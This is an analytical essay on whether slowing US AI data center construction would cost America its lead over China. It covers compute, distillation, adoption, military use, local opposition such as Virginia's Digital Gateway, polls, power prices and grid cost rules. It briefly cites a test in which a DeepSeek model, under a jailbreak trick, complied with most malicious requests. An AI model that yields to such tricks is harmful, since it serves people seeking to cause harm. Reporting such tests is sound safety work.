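The argument relies on AI speeding up AI research. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better training methods and better models. Those models then do more of the research. Anthropic argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage," and then into a lasting lead in AI.

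If the leader is seven months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of research, it will make progress that would have taken 14 months at the old pace before the follower reaches the same point. If AI made research ten times as fast, the leader would make nearly six years' worth of progress in that time.

But the follower is still only seven months behind, and it speeds up too once its own models are good enough. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader uses those seven months to do something the follower can't undo, or if the follower has too few chips to speed up as much. Anthropic's argument about compute supports the second possibility.

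This is the best reason to think that losing compute now would matter more than losing the same amount later. But in the paper, Anthropic proposes closing loopholes in chip controls, stopping the copying of models and promoting American AI abroad. It does not propose building data centers faster in the United States, although the company had argued for that in 2025. In the paper's bad scenario, China catches up by using American chips and models, not because American construction is slow.

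### Why the lead might not last

Anthropic itself describes the competition as an ongoing contest with no finish line. Alvin Graylin goes further in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, arguing that AI improves continuously, that no single threshold makes a country all-powerful, and that rivals can reproduce whatever the leader builds. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

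Legal scholars writing for Lawfare make a similar objection to the idea of a race. But the nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because if AI greatly sped up research, four years could bring more progress than the previous few decades. Graylin replies that a country could turn a short lead into permanent dominance only by launching an untested, all-out attack, and that the other side's response would devastate both.

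Copying also makes a lead hard to keep. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on answers from a powerful one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

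Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer that copies a model this way still needs chips. People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that engineering, data and model design mattered too.

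American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. Their safeguards contributed to Z.AI's delay, according to The Business Times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot changed its sources after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it.

To the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. They could use distillation to close much of the gap during a delay, but it would be much less help in getting ahead.

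Open-weight models spread even faster, since nobody has to copy them in secret. This benefits the United States too. Graylin points out that the American company Cursor built its own programming model on one of Moonshot's. Once a developer has released a model's weights, no government can take them back, so a lead in open-weight models gives a country influence but little control over the models.

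The cost of any given ability is also falling. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of the leader's budget could afford today's best result in seven or eight months. That delay is close to the measured gap between Chinese and American models, but the match may be a coincidence, because Epoch AI measured the cost of running models, not training them.

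Falling costs matter most for uses that don't require the best model. A government can monitor its citizens' messages with last year's model, and no plausible American lead would stop it. The American lead would be most valuable in contests between rival AI systems, such as cyberattacks and cyberdefense, where having a better system than the opponent still matters however cheap older models become.

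### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether having the best models matters as much as Anthropic thinks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he draws on his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which examines more than ten technologies that, like electricity, changed many industries. He found that such technologies took decades to spread. The countries that gained the most power from them were the ones that spread them widely through their economies, not always the ones that invented them.

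Electricity also changed armed forces gradually, mainly through communication, transportation and logistics. Ding thinks worries about swarms of AI drones are misdirected.

By this standard, China is weaker than one would expect from its models. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though the country has strong providers such as Alibaba. Ding calls such a shortfall a "diffusion deficit." Graylin also thinks use matters more than invention, but he believes China is ahead. He cites the more than 100 million people who use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot each day, the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-weight models, and China's 54 percent share of new industrial robots.

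Both claims can be true, because Ding describes businesses' computer systems, while Graylin mostly describes consumers, software developers and factories. Business use is probably the better guide to economic strength, since a chatbot with 100 million users may do little for productivity if its users' employers still keep records on old servers. The robots, however, are a more serious point in China's favor.

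The strongest reply to Ding is that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the work needed to adopt it. AI agents can already rewrite a company's software, whereas people had to redesign factories to use electric motors. One reader of Ding's newsletter complained that he too readily dismissed the possibility that AI will improve massively in a short time by helping to build its successors.

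Ding discusses this possibility using OpenAI's account of building a product with no human-written code. The three engineers on the project had to change how they worked, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality AI output. Ding asks how long such changes would take across a whole economy or army. The example only moderately supports his view, because the small team did adjust and later models' output may need less cleanup.

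If Ding is right, a one-year delay in building data centers matters little, because adoption will take much longer than that for other reasons. A long delay would matter more, because businesses need compute to run AI, and a lasting shortage would keep prices high just as they were deciding how to reorganize around AI.

### From private data centers to military power

Anthropic expects military use to follow quickly. It writes that a government could deploy a new ability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, "in weeks, not years." Ding replies that the paper's source for this discusses the war in Ukraine, where both sides urgently need to shorten testing. Ding also says much evidence suggests people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

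Approving an AI model for the most sensitive US military work can take more than 12 months, according to Graylin. He adds that American forces reportedly planned their 2026 operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude. With delays that long, a seven-month lead in models would disappear before the armed forces could use it. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, although Ding argues that China's armed forces are well behind in using civilian technology. The United States could gain more military advantage by shortening its approval process than by opening data centers a few months earlier.

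Cybersecurity may be an exception, because a new model can find flaws in software as soon as it is built. Firefox's developers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American systems. Graylin replies that even this advantage was brief, because OpenAI soon had a publicly available model that was about as good.

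American companies and their government can disagree sharply over how the companies' AI is used, yet data center advocates usually treat the companies' compute as if it belonged to the country. Anthropic, for example, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers that a hostile power might exploit.

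An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

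Anthropic's compute was in American hands throughout the dispute, but the government still couldn't use it on its own terms. The Pentagon chose to treat Anthropic as a threat even though its models were among the best in the world. The Pentagon could still buy from other American companies, so the dispute probably did little to reduce the country's military power. In a war, the government might also use emergency powers to get what it needed. But a new data center adds to military strength only if its owner and the government can agree on its use, or if the government can force the owner to cooperate.

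China's government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones. Graylin describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive commercial industry but accepts that the state can direct companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. Chinese rules also require companies to report software flaws to the authorities, which might give the government early access to any flaws a powerful model finds. Ding thinks this concern has some merit but cites a study that found it unclear who must report under the rules and doubtful that officials could handle so many reports.

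The United States also benefits from privately owned computing power even without military contracts. AI companies pay taxes, help other businesses become more productive and make foreign customers depend on American technology. These benefits add to American power, but they build up slowly, and a short delay would do little lasting harm.

### Whether the race itself is the danger

Some people want to slow AI down because they think competition makes it more dangerous. Developers who fear that a rival is about to overtake them may release models with less testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach could provoke a conflict with China and ruin the chances of a global agreement on AI safety. On this view, slowing down could be worthwhile even if the United States lost some of its lead.

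Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a country well ahead can test its models carefully and has more influence over its rival's behavior. If the United States paused alone, the race would tighten, and Chinese developers, who seem less careful, could take the lead. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to Anthropic. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

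Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues that models a race in which each team knows only its own ability. In that model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous if ability matters little compared with cutting corners on safety, but can make it safer if ability matters more. Ding also points out that tighter chip controls make it harder to get China's cooperation on safety. Graylin would rather have the two countries talk and eventually develop the most powerful AI together, but that depends on trust, and neither government has shown much sign of trusting the other.

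A pause by both countries would avoid handing China the lead, but an American moratorium alone can't make China pause. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to address this, and it would slow China as long as China depended on American chips. The bill would still be a crude safety measure, because it would limit new data centers but let developers train riskier models in existing ones.

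## Whether building without local consent weakens national capacity

The first four premises compare the United States with China. Premise 5, which concerns only the United States, is that building at full speed yields more capacity over time than building with local consent.

A project has local legitimacy when the people it affects accept that officials decided on it fairly and that its burdens and benefits are fairly divided. A project can be legitimate without being popular, as when residents dislike a landfill but accept it because they had a real chance to stop it and lost the vote.

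Legitimacy is different from legal authority. In 2025, Virginia's Court of Appeals rejected a claim that county supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what people said at a public hearing. Under that ruling, supervisors could legally ignore every speaker, but few of the speakers would think the decision fair. Legitimacy also does not require every neighbor's consent, because that requirement would let one household veto a project that thousands wanted.

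### How Digital Gateway failed

Digital Gateway was supposed to be the largest data center campus in the world, with as many as 37 buildings on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026) traces it to late 2020, when landowners approached county supervisors about selling to data center developers. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board, wanted the county to depend less on taxes from homes. The county expected about $65 million in revenue from data centers in fiscal year 2020 and expects about $550 million in fiscal 2027.

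The board changed the county's land-use plan in November 2022 to allow the campus, and the developers QTS and Compass then applied to rezone the land. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Raphael, 2026), the county's planning commission and professional staff both advised the board to refuse. The staff did so partly because the developers had not submitted the exact footprints of the buildings.

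The board scheduled a hearing for December 12, 2023, shortly before Wheeler's term ended. State law required two newspaper notices at least six days apart, and a county ordinance required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. The county's clerk asked The Washington Post to run the first notice on November 28 but did not answer an email asking for confirmation, so the newspaper never printed it. The county then ran notices on December 2, 5 and 9. The first two were three days apart, and the last appeared three days before the hearing. Residents could not see the documents the notices described until December 7.

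When the hearing opened, Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone it until the county had given proper notice, which he said would avoid a lawsuit. The board rejected his motion, five to three. It then heard six hours of presentations and more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night, the developers submitted revised commitments that the staff had no time to check thoroughly. The board approved the rezonings four to three, with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began.

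Two groups of residents sued within the 30 days the law allowed. One judge dismissed the first suit in October 2024, but another ruled in August 2025 that the rezonings had never been valid. The Court of Appeals agreed on March 31, 2026. Compass and the county gave up, and QTS ended the project on July 2, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*. By then, more than 30 months had passed since the vote, while postponing the hearing to give proper notice could have taken a few weeks.

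People disagree about what ended the project. The faulty notice let a court cancel the approval, and a lack of political support kept the developers from getting another. The headline of *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus* (Uko, 2026) attributes the outcome to "a newspaper-notice technicality," but a county can fix a faulty notice by printing a new one and voting again. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported the residents in court, said that voters had removed the project's supporters from the board and that the new board would not have approved it. Her account fits the new board's unanimous rejection of another campus of nearly 2,000 acres on July 7, reported in *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (WTOP, 2026).

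This also suggests why the old board hurried. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group that fought the project in court, says a "lame-duck" board pushed the rezonings through. A postponement might have moved the vote into the new board's term and ended the project. Even that would have saved the developers more than two years of litigation and, by the Trust's count, saved the county more than $1.6 million in legal fees.

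More consultation might not have rescued the campus. *Doomed from the start* (Lifton, 2026) blames a badly chosen site and infrastructure limits that the developers could not fix. One opponent estimated that the buildings would need 3 to 6 gigawatts of power, and the plans showed 14 substations. If Lifton is right, honestly seeking consent would have helped mainly by sending the developers elsewhere in 2022 instead of 2026.

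The opponent's estimate equals a quarter to a half of the capacity that Sightline expected the country to add in 2026. The campus would have taken many years to build and power, so the country did not lose that much in any one year. QTS is also still investing elsewhere in Virginia, including $5 billion in the center of the state, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

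### From one town to the next

A failed project matters more if it makes the next one harder to build. Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Groups also collected nearly as many petition signatures in the first three months of 2026 as in the previous six. Data Center Watch attributes the surge partly to an "opposition playbook" that communities have learned to use. A group in one county can copy another group's legal arguments, questions for developers and draft ordinance, which makes new opposition easier to start.

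The tracker's later count was 843 groups, only ten more. Either the growth nearly stopped after March or much of the earlier jump came from finding groups that already existed. The count also doesn't measure how many people belong to the groups or how often they win.

Moving a project can also spread the opposition. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected the same air and water. The institute concludes that towns cannot protect themselves alone, and that only a national pause would stop developers from seeking out the weakest rules. More than 200 environmental groups have asked for such a pause. Moving projects protects American computing capacity from local bans, but it also gives opponents a reason to seek a national one.

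In Festus, Missouri, several city council members lost their seats after approving a data center, according to *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House communications official under President Trump. After seeing such defeats, a council member in another town may prefer a general moratorium to a vote on a particular project, because it postpones the choice between angering residents and facing a developer's lawyers. That would help explain why some places with no proposed data centers have passed bans. A general ban blocks more capacity than rejecting a single project, since it stops good projects along with bad ones.

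Even counties that welcomed the industry have become more cautious. Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's largest data center market, used to approve many projects automatically if they met its zoning rules. It has since moved away from automatic approval (Route Fifty, *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?*, 2026). In October 2026, Amazon dropped plans for data centers on a former university campus in the county after residents and elected officials opposed them (Alnwick, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, 2026).

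None of this proves that unfair decisions caused the opposition to grow. Developers proposed many more data centers in 2026, and newspapers and politicians paid the projects far more attention. Loudoun's residents had lived beside data centers for years, and noise, land use and power lines could have turned them against new ones even if officials had made every decision fairly.

### What polls ask

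Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence," with no neutral option, and 71 percent were opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that when people could say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area, a quarter did so and 61 percent were opposed.

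NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports a poll for Heatmap Pro that has been run four times in a year with the same wording. The newest large poll is from Rasmussen Reports, which asked likely voters about a proposal to build a data center in their community (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Opposed | Opposed when the pollster asked earlier |
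|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% | Not asked before |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 49% in February and March |
| Heatmap Pro, via NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | 42% in August 2025 |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | 57% | 52% in July |

Measured opposition to data centers depends heavily on a poll's wording and sample. The lowest recent figure, 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in favor, comes from *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a survey for the technology think tank ITIF. Even in that survey, data centers had the least support of ten kinds of local development. The upward trend is more certain than the level, because opposition rose in each of the three polls that repeated a question.

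Most of these people are imagining what it would be like to live beside a data center. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans say they know for sure that there is one near their home, although about 38 percent live within five miles of one. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how existing data centers affect their neighbors, but they do show what a council member considering a new proposal is likely to hear.

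Opposition is also strong where developers are going. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, says investment is shifting from Northern Virginia toward Texas and the Midwest. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 76 percent of Midwesterners and 75 percent of Southerners oppose a local data center, compared with 68 percent in the East and 63 percent in the West. The regional samples are small, but they give no sign that developers will face less opposition inland.

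The growing opposition to local data centers has more to do with the buildings than with AI itself. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. About 60 percent of both frequent and light AI users were opposed, compared with 64 percent of people who never used it. Winning people over to AI may therefore do little to gain their consent for a data center.

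### Electricity bills

Power prices can turn people against data centers even when they live far from one. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, found that half of Americans in the summer of 2026 thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38 percent in January. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 percent over the same period.

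The connection is clearest in PJM, whose grid serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and customers pay for those commitments through their bills. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024. It rose to about $270 for the next year, and the auctions in July and December 2025 ended at PJM's price cap, about $330. A plant that PJM credits with 1,000 megawatts would earn about $11 million a year at the first price and about $120 million at the last.

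PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated what the three expensive auctions would have cost without data centers. It attributed about $23 billion, nearly half of the total, to data centers. The estimate includes data centers that PJM expected as well as those already running, so customers are partly paying for buildings that may never open. Prices also rose because power plants were retiring and new ones were slow to connect to the grid. These auctions account for only part of a household's electricity bill.

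Energy Secretary Wright's claim that data centers lower prices can be true where a grid has spare capacity, because a large new customer helps pay for existing lines. But the PJM grid was short of capacity, so new demand raised the price for everyone.

Consent is harder to define when a data center raises costs outside the county that hosts it. The host county collects the taxes, while customers in other counties share the higher capacity costs and have no vote on the project. Even if the host county approves, those customers may feel that someone else agreed on their behalf. They can respond only in state elections. In November 2025, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey, which is in the PJM grid region, after promising to freeze electricity rates. Higher bills can turn a local zoning question into a statewide one, and a governor or legislature can stop far more capacity than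 a county board can.

### When the slower path delivers more

Winning local consent could add more data center capacity, even if it delays opening. Suppose developers plan ten data centers of 1 gigawatt each. If they build as fast as possible, opponents force them to cancel four, and the other six open in month 24. If they take six more months to win consent, only one fails, and the other nine open in month 30.

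The fast program has six gigawatts running from month 24. By month 30, it has delivered 36 gigawatt-months, equivalent to using one gigawatt for 36 months. The slower program then starts with nine gigawatts and gains three gigawatt-months on the fast one every month. It catches up in month 42, when each has delivered 108, and stays ahead after that.

The answer depends on how many cancellations the extra time prevents.

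| Canceled when built fast | Canceled when built with consent | Extra time for consent | Month when the slower program catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 months | 42 |
| 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 months | 51 |
| 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 months | 78 |
| 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 months | Never |
| 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 months | 66 |
| 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 12 months | 60 |

If winning local consent saves three in ten projects from cancellation, a program that seeks it catches up fairly soon with one that doesn't, even when consent takes a full year to win. If it saves only one in ten, catching up takes years, and by then the chips in the first buildings would be out of date.

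The example also assumes that a canceled project never returns. If every canceled data center eventually opens elsewhere, seeking consent loses 60 gigawatt-months, because ten data centers each open six months late, but it keeps three of them from having to move. That is worthwhile only if moving a project would delay it by more than 20 months. Displacement therefore weakens the case for seeking consent, just as it weakens the case against local moratoriums.

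Nobody has measured cancellation rates, and Data Center Watch's totals don't show them because they include delays. A fair test would compare projects that sought local consent with similar projects that did not. Developers who take more care with residents may also choose better sites, so a lower failure rate among their projects would not prove that consultation was the cause.

The rates can also change. Developers have begun to sue over local refusals and have already had some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. If they usually win, building fast will lead to fewer lost projects than it does now. Those wins could also convince residents that their votes don't count, which would make a statewide ban more attractive to them.

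A gigawatt of computing power may also be worth more if it comes sooner. If AI starts greatly speeding up AI research in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, a country would want its computing power as soon as possible, even if it ended up with less in 2031. But a developer that started today would not open the fast data centers in the example until December 2028. The argument for haste is stronger for sites already under construction, which opponents rarely stop.

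### Why consent might not be worth seeking

The Digital Gateway case also supports the view that local objectors have too much power. The successful plaintiffs were a homeowners' association and 11 other landowners. Three of them had spoken at the hearing, so they knew about it, but the court ruled that a resident who took part can still enforce the public's right to proper notice. A dozen plaintiffs could have stopped a project with wide support in the same way.

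When a data center is blocked, the county loses tax revenue and people across the country lose some computing power. Those benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, while the noise and construction traffic affect a few hundred households, who have a much stronger reason to organize. Broad local consent would leave fewer people wanting to sue, but some still might. In Prince William County, though, the plaintiffs had wider support, since voters had also replaced the supervisors who disagreed with them.

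Concessions can also fail to win local consent. Pfeiffer cites the Stratos project on 40,000 acres of ranchland in Box Elder County, Utah. Its developers plan to generate all their own power from gas and stay off the local grid, so the project should not raise anyone's electricity bill. They say the site will use less water than the farming it replaces. But more than 3,700 people filed protests over its water rights. After the county approved the project, opponents began seeking a referendum to reverse the decision.

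Stratos is good evidence that engineering alone doesn't settle these disputes, but weaker evidence about consent. One commissioner told the crowd at a heated meeting to "grow up," so the case is a poor test of whether people will accept a decision they consider fair. But if most residents oppose any data center, a fair process may produce more refusals. The slower program in the example would then lose more than one project in ten.

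Opinion is not fixed, however. Heatmap's respondents were about evenly divided in August 2025, and a quarter of Annenberg's respondents took neither side in 2026. The argument about China does not seem to be the best way to persuade undecided people. When the Rainey Center tested arguments for data centers, those about taxes and jobs consistently did better than the one about China and national security, though that one was also somewhat persuasive. In Annenberg's survey, people who expected AI to hurt the United States in its competition with China outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 percentage points.

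Developers in Chinese cities such as Ulanqab face much less visible resistance. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), by the polling company Public First, calls strong opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment." This puts the United States at a disadvantage, but American developers can't avoid it by building without local consent, because residents who feel ignored can go to court and vote. Rushing the hearing in Prince William County, Virginia, did not let developers build as fast as they could have in China.

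### Claims of foreign influence

Some supporters of data centers say foreign governments are behind part of the opposition. The Atlantic Council article that warns of a backlash says "recent disclosures" indicate that China, Russia and Iran are working to stir up opposition in American communities. It does not identify the disclosures, describe any campaign or say how many Americans one reached. It also describes the opposition as both foreign and "homegrown" and says residents' concerns about land, water, energy and jobs are legitimate.

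The claim is plausible because China would benefit from slower American construction, and foreign governments have long tried to make American political disputes worse. But it is much easier to show that a campaign exists than that it changed anything, since a network of fake accounts can post thousands of messages that almost nobody reads. Evidence of an effect would have to connect the messages to people who then joined a group, signed a petition or changed their vote, and the Atlantic Council article contains no such evidence.

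The opposition appears to have mostly domestic causes. The Digital Gateway plaintiffs were landowners near the site, and their case arose from a county clerk's unanswered email. In Gallup's follow-up survey, opponents most often mentioned water and energy use, pollution, local quality of life and costs. PJM's customers can see from their own bills that they are paying more. Foreign accounts may amplify these complaints, and the government should expose any that do, but removing those accounts would probably leave most of the opposition in place.

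Exaggerating foreign influence could also make local consent harder to win. A homeowner who opposes a substation behind their garden is unlikely to trust a developer who suggests that China prompted the objection.

### What happened to nuclear power

Both sides of the data center debate can cite the history of American nuclear power as a warning. Pfeiffer uses it to show the harm done when a country stops building. By his account, utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 alone but none for three decades after 1978, and they abandoned nearly half of the 253 they had ordered. Suppliers and skilled workers moved to other work. When a utility later built new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it finished years late and billions of dollars over budget. China, meanwhile, has 61 reactors in operation and 39 under construction.

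Reactor orders had already dried up before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 made nuclear power much more controversial, so the timing doesn't fit Pfeiffer's explanation of "hysteric opposition" very well. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew far more slowly than utilities had expected, while interest rates and construction costs rose, and many planned reactors no longer made financial sense. Protests and new safety rules added delays and expense, but no national moratorium stopped the industry.

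The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, better illustrates how losing local trust can keep a finished project from being used. Its owner had federal permission to build the plant and completed it for about $6 billion. But Suffolk County had decided in 1983 that it could not safely evacuate residents in an emergency, and it refused to take part in planning for one. Without the cooperation of local officials, the plant never sold power commercially, and its owner agreed in 1989 to close it. Customers paid for much of the plant through their bills.

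Pfeiffer's own example of success, the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, was costly. Seabrook now supplies nearly 8 percent of New England's electricity, and he is glad that protesters failed to stop it. But nearby Massachusetts refused for years to cooperate on evacuation plans. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. One reactor opened in 1990, after 14 years, and the owners canceled the second.

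Neither lesson transfers neatly to data centers. A reactor took a decade or more to build, so a utility could lose billions if demand or politics changed during construction. A data center takes about two years, and demand for computing is still growing. Nuclear suppliers lost their skills because American orders stopped almost completely for decades. A national moratorium lasting many years could do the same to the companies that build data centers, but a one-year pause in New York will not, since they can keep working in other states.

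Data centers face more local opposition than nuclear plants do. Opposition to a local nuclear plant peaked at 63 percent in Gallup's polls, in 2001 and 2005, and has since fallen to 53 percent, while 71 percent oppose a local data center. Gallup has no comparable figures from the years just after Three Mile Island, when opposition to nuclear plants may have been higher. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Brad Carson, a former congressman who now works on AI regulation, suggests one reason for the difference. He says it was hard enough 30 years ago to persuade people to live near a power plant that would light their own homes, and developers are now asking them to accept one for a technology that, by the companies' own account, may take their jobs.

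## Rules that could win consent, and the time they cost

Governments have options between letting companies build at full speed and stopping them. In many of these, a developer pays more or accepts limits in exchange for faster approval. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose fast-track reviews for data centers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. In their model, opening three months late costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $178 million, so a government that can save a developer three months can ask for large concessions in return.

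### Charging data centers for the grid they need

When a utility builds a line or substation for a large customer, it often spreads part of the cost across all customers' bills. Suppose it spends $200 million on equipment for a data center that will use a tenth of the utility's electricity. If customers share the cost in proportion to their use, the data center pays $20 million and the other customers pay $180 million. A cost-allocation rate would charge the data center the full $200 million.

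The House voted 417–3 in September 2026 for a bill that would make this a federal standard for customers of 100 megawatts or more, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). One version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), requires rates that recover "the full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment the customer makes necessary. But the bill would add this standard to a 1978 law that generally requires state regulators to consider such standards but not to adopt them. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

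On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which mostly speeds up federal permits. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). States can use the money to lower other customers' rates.

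*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers this way, $35 billion more than under current policy. Spread over ten years, the $55 billion comes to $5.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what American hyperscalers were due to invest in 2026. But ratepayers may lose some of this protection. According to an unsigned draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), the Senate has passed another bill, S. 5854, that would create exemptions for data centers.

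Other customers also need protection from data centers that never open or use much less power than they requested. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved terms meant to provide this protection for new data centers above 25 megawatts served by AEP Ohio. These data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including four years to build up their use. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays grid charges for 85. Developers must also show that they can afford the project and pay a fee if they cancel.

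After AEP Ohio's new rate took effect, requests for power from data centers fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, and the utility no longer has to plan for them. But it had stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023, mainly because its transmission lines were full, and it didn't start again until the new terms were in place more than two years later.

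The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines, now wants similar guarantees across much of the country. FERC's June 2026 orders call for minimum payments from large customers, backed by strict credit requirements, according to the law firm White & Case. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

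Even a perfect rule for grid upgrades would not have prevented most of the rise in PJM's capacity prices, which reflected a shortage of power plants. Easing that shortage takes more supply or less demand at peak hours.

### Bringing power or using less at peak hours

A developer can add electricity supply by building generators on site or by signing a contract that pays for a new power plant elsewhere. An early study by the Institute for Progress found on-site generation the most practical way to power 5-gigawatt sites within five years. The developer pays for the generators, and the local grid needs fewer upgrades. But on-site gas plants can lose local support even when they protect residents from higher electricity bills, as in New Mexico and Utah. A contract for a distant plant avoids that problem, but the plant has to wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid.

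To press developers to bring new supply, PJM proposed curtailing, or cutting power to, large customers that lacked matching new generation. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

Voluntary cutbacks have better prospects. If a data center's owner agrees to use less power at peak hours, the utility may not need to finish every upgrade before connecting it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed completing the grid-connection studies for these customers in as little as 60 days, and FERC's June orders require grid operators to accommodate them, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators*. The American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that writing a general rule instead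 would have taken two to five years.

PJM is also creating an interruptible service for data centers with their own generators. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that these data centers could use the service to connect before the grid upgrades are complete.

The Duke researchers' estimate that 100 gigawatts could connect this way comes from a calculation, and real trials have been much smaller. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips by 25 percent for three hours. Its chief executive, Varun Sivaram, argues in his CFR article that building power plants too hastily would raise prices and turn people against AI. That is plausible, but data centers could also annoy neighbors if they cut their use of grid power by running diesel generators.

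### Payments and promises to host communities

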